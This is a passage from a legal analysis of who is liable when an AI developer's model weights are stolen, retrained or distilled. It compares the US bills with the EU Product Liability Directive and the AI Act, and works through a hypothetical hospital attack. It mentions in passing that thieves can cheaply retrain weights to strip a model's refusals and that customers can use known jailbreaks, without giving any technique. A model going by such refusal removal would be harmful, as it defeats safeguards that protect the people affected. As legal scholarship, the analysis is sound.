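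Trahan proposed a stricter rule on 7 October in a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. At Hawley's hearing a week earlier, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, had urged Congress to adopt strict liability. He also warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human criminals.

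In September, Senate leaders, including the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a broader bill that would require the most advanced developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could also block the release of certain models, and that companies could challenge its decision in court. The bill would override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether their duty of care would cover the storage of weights as well as the design of models. Storage matters because someone could still steal a dangerous model after the government had blocked its release.

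### One theft under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model and keeps the weights private. A thief copies them, spends $50,000 on training that removes the model's refusals and improves its hacking, and posts the result online. A criminal who has never met the thief downloads it and uses it to attack a hospital, and a patient dies.

If SB 1047 had become law, the attorney general would have looked at how well the developer had secured the model before the theft. If the security was unreasonably weak, the state could have sought damages and a penalty of up to $20 million, but it would have had to persuade a court that the weak security caused the death despite the two crimes in between. The thief's retraining would not have excused the developer, whose violation came first, and the thief had spent far too little to count as the model's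 new developer. If the security was reasonable, the developer would have owed nothing under the bill.

Under a federal law based on the White House framework, the developer would argue that the retraining and the attack were both unlawful uses by third parties, for which a state could not hold it liable. The hospital and the patient's family would reply that they were suing over the developer's own carelessness. The outcome would depend on whether the law clearly allowed such a claim. If it didn't, even a developer that left its weights on an open server might avoid liability.

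Under the CLAIM Act, the developer could not defend itself by showing that its security was excellent. The court would instead have to decide whether a model that a thief has stolen and retrained is still the developer's, and whether the crimes of the thief and the attacker break the chain of causation. If the court held the developer liable, a company that took every reasonable precaution and still lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service would owe the family as much as one that had hardly protected its weights.

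## European law: defective products, altered models and the duty to secure weights

Trahan's CLAIM Act is only a draft, but the European Union is about to apply strict liability to AI. Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods even if they took reasonable care. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, extends this rule to software, including AI systems. It covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026.

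The new rule mostly applies to products that a company has supplied itself, so someone harmed by a stolen or distilled copy may get no compensation from the original developer.

### What makes software defective

Under the directive, software is a product whether customers install it on a device or use it over the internet, so a developer that sells access to its model through an API counts as a manufacturer. Information and "mere source code" are not products. A bare file of weights would probably count as software rather than information, because the directive's preamble describes software as something that can cause damage when it runs, which is also true of a model.

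A victim has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public may expect or than the law requires. Courts consider the product's foreseeable uses, whether it can learn after it goes on sale and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements. Weak cybersecurity can therefore be a defect in a product that otherwise works well.

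If a defect and another person's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability stays the same. It can shrink if the victim was careless, for example by not installing an update. In an attack like WannaCry, a patient's compensation should not shrink because the hospital didn't install a patch, since the patient isn't responsible for the hospital's actions. Manufacturers can't limit their liability by contract, and member states can't cap it.

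The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. However, these rules don't help a victim find out whose model an attacker used.

### Who can claim, and for what

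Under the directive, only natural persons have a right to compensation, so the hospital has none. If the attack kills a patient, the family can claim. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work, and the loss of data that the owner didn't use professionally. It doesn't cover the hospital's deleted patient records or lost income. If the same malware destroyed a patient's holiday photos, the patient could claim the cost of recovering them.

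The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. Within that time, victims have three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

### Which countries are ready

A directive requires governments to turn it into national law, in this case by 9 December 2026. A late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve of the other 24 member states had draft laws, and five had made no known progress.

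Germany has since adopted its new law, which parliament passed on 8 October and the government published on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Austria had only a ministry's draft five days before the deadline. If a country misses the deadline, victims normally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

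The 1985 rules still apply to products that went on the market before 9 December 2026, which includes nearly every current AI model. Lawyers disputed whether those rules covered software. If a developer's update substantially changes an old model, the new rules apply, because the directive treats the result as a new product.

### When a hacker misuses the developer's service

No court has yet applied the new directive, so what follows is interpretation of its text.

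Suppose a hospital uses a developer's hosted model to calculate drug doses. A hacker exploits a security hole in the service and changes the answers, and a patient dies of an overdose. The family has a strong claim against the developer. The preamble to the EU's Product Liability Directive includes almost this example, a third party who exploits a product's cybersecurity vulnerability. The family doesn't have to show that the developer was careless, and the developer can't reduce what it owes by blaming the hacker.

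The claim is weaker if the hacker is an ordinary customer who persuades the model to help attack the hospital. The family would have to show that a model giving such help is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, but the preamble's examples are children and machine operators who lose concentration, not criminals. The family could reply that developers train their models to refuse such requests and tell the public so. A court might agree that people are entitled to expect those refusals to withstand a well-known jailbreak. If it did, the customer's crime would not reduce the developer's liability, but the family would still have to prove that the model's help contributed to the death.

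A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would be hard to use for a jailbreak that researchers had already published. Member states may restrict the defence, and Finland doesn't allow it, according to Reed Smith.

### When a thief retrains stolen weights

In the earlier example, a thief spent $50,000 retraining a stolen $200 million model, and a patient died when a criminal used the copy to attack a hospital.

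A manufacturer is not liable if it can show that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. According to the preamble, manufacturers should not be liable when somebody else caused a product to leave the manufacturing process "against their will". This closely fits the theft of a model that the developer had never released. But "putting into service" means a product's first commercial use in the EU, so a developer whose European staff already used the unreleased model at work might lose this defence.

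The outcome is less certain if the developer also sold access to the same model in Europe. The family would argue that the developer had placed the model on the market, and that the directive treats software as a product however a company supplies it. The developer would answer that it had supplied a service with filters and account checks, and had never supplied the thief's file. The developer's reading seems better, because the directive defines placing on the market as supplying a product. But a developer can keep selling access to a model after someone steals a copy, which a shop can't do with a stolen object, and the directive doesn't deal with that possibility.

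Even if the family won this point, the developer could argue that the defect arose only when the thief retrained the model. Manufacturers can't use that defence for changes within their control, including changes to products they can still update, but a developer can't update a stolen copy.

Proof of careless storage might not help the family's claim either. Under the directive, weak cybersecurity counts when it makes the product defective, but a forgotten backup or a badly chosen password is a weakness in the developer's own organisation. A developer that ships a model on phones is more exposed to liability, because it did place those weights on the market and the app's protection is part of the product. It could still point to the later retraining in its defence.

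The thief may take over the developer's role. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as its manufacturer. If safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.
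- It creates a new danger, changes the nature of the danger or increases the risk.

Retraining a model to hack hospitals meets the second condition. It may not meet the first, because a careful developer's risk assessment will mention that thieves may remove the refusals. Read literally, the first condition would then keep the thief from becoming the manufacturer because the developer had been careful. A court would probably try to avoid such an odd result.

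A thief who sells the copy is acting commercially, but one who posts it on a forum for fun may not be. Either thief may be anonymous or have no money. The family could have a good claim against a thief they can't find, but no claim against the company that could pay.

### When a company sells a distilled student

If a company trains a student model on answers from the developer's model and sells the student in Europe, the company is the student's manufacturer because it developed it. The family can therefore sue the company without relying on the rule about modifications. The developer made a different product, the teacher model, which nobody used in the attack.

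The family could argue that the teacher's answers are a defective component of the student, since the directive makes component manufacturers liable and a component can be intangible. This argument would probably fail. The directive excludes information from its definition of a product, and it is hard to call a correct answer to a programming question defective. The maker of a component is also not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product, and the student's maker chose the training data and the safeguards.

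The directive gives victims more help against a foreign distiller. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A family might therefore recover damages for harm caused by a Chinese company's model without enforcing a judgment in China.

### Published weights and open-source software

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, so a student who publishes a small model as a hobby is exempt. If a company builds that model into a product it sells, the company, not the student, can be liable for the model's defects.

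A large company that publishes weights free of charge probably can't rely on this exemption. Supply can be commercial even when it is free. The exemption also requires openly shared source code that people may freely use, change and pass on, and many open-weight licences don't meet that requirement. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, has the impression that a business connection matters more than whether the product is free, but isn't certain. If that is right, a company that publishes weights has placed them on the market and can't use the defence available after a theft. A victim would still have to prove that the model was defective. The company could then escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after publication, for instance when someone else retrained the model.

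### The duty to secure weights

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies directly in every member state, regulates the storage of weights. It covers companies based anywhere in the world if they place general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's preamble mentions model theft and accidental leaks.

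The Code of Practice turns these duties into more specific commitments. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories have to define which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outsiders without state support. This security goal is close to RAND's level 3. The Code's measures include encrypting weights and keeping a register of every device and place that stores them.

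A signatory doesn't have to protect a model this way if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. The exemption is sensible because, as Manning argued after the LLaMA leak, stealing a weaker model adds little to what misusers can already get.

If someone copies the weights without permission in a serious security breach, signatories must normally make a first report to the EU's AI Office within five days. This duty applies even if no one is injured, unlike the reporting duty under the weight-theft clause of California's SB 53.

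The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said the Commission began asking companies about their safety practices about three weeks later (interview in Jahangir, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026). The companies reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026, had amended the Act (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It postponed rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, but not the duty to secure weights.

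The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for failing to secure a model, even if nobody had misused it. The hospital and the patient's family would receive none of the money. The family could argue that a breach of the Act means the court should presume the product was defective, but the developer could still reply that it never placed the stolen copy on the market.

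The security duty may also fail to cover models that a developer keeps for its own use, because the duty applies only when a developer places a model on the EU market. According to Jahangir, scientific advisers want stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use in Europe.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act calls the company responsible for a model its provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if

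$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation used in training. If the modifier can't estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. SB 1047 set a fixed number for retraining instead.

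If computing costs the same for everyone, the thief in the example would have to spend about $67 million on retraining to pass the EU threshold. The thief spent $50,000, or 0.025 per cent of the original training cost. The threshold spares thousands of companies that adapt models for ordinary work from a lot of paperwork. But according to Freshfields, it is a proxy for a significant change in a model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. It is a poor guide to risk because, like SB 1047's threshold, it does not cover cheap retraining that removes refusals.

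In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining the compute threshold with a test of whether the modification creates or increases a risk. They also want the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive to match, so that whoever becomes a model's new provider also becomes its new manufacturer. Under their combined test, the thief could well qualify as both. If courts matched the two laws but considered only compute, retraining that used little compute would never make anyone a manufacturer.

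It is less clear whether distillation counts as modification. Hacker and Holweg place it at the top of their scale of ways to customise a model, above further training. They also describe it as building new models from interactions with an existing one. That description fits the Chinese campaigns better, because the copiers never had Claude's weights to modify.

The models DeepSeek distilled from R1 show why the compute threshold is hard to apply to distillation. DeepSeek made them by training Llama and Qwen on R1's answers, so it modified Llama and Qwen but not R1. On a natural reading, the threshold concerns the model that supplied the starting weights, not the one that supplied the answers. A company that distils Claude into its own model and sells that model in Europe would then be the provider of a new model, with its own duties under the Act, and Anthropic would have no duty to secure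 or monitor it.

### The withdrawn directive and national law

In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have given victims, including companies, easier access to evidence, and let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

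Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that if a phone charger explodes, "we never call it innovative", and we make the manufacturer pay. The comparison fits defective AI products, which the Product Liability Directive already covers. Van Sparrentak's proposed law would go further by also covering the development and testing of AI, so it could apply to a model before its developer had sold anything. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. The Act requires developers to secure their models, but it doesn't provide compensation when they fail to do so.

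For now, the hospital has to rely on national law. The Product Liability Directive still allows other claims, including claims for carelessness, so the hospital could sue the developer for guarding its weights badly. In France, anyone whose fault causes damage must generally compensate for it, even if the loss is purely financial. German law mainly protects listed interests such as health and property, so a hospital that had lost only income would usually need another basis for its claim. It might argue that the AI Act's security duty is partly meant to protect organisations like itself, and that the developer should therefore pay for breaching it.
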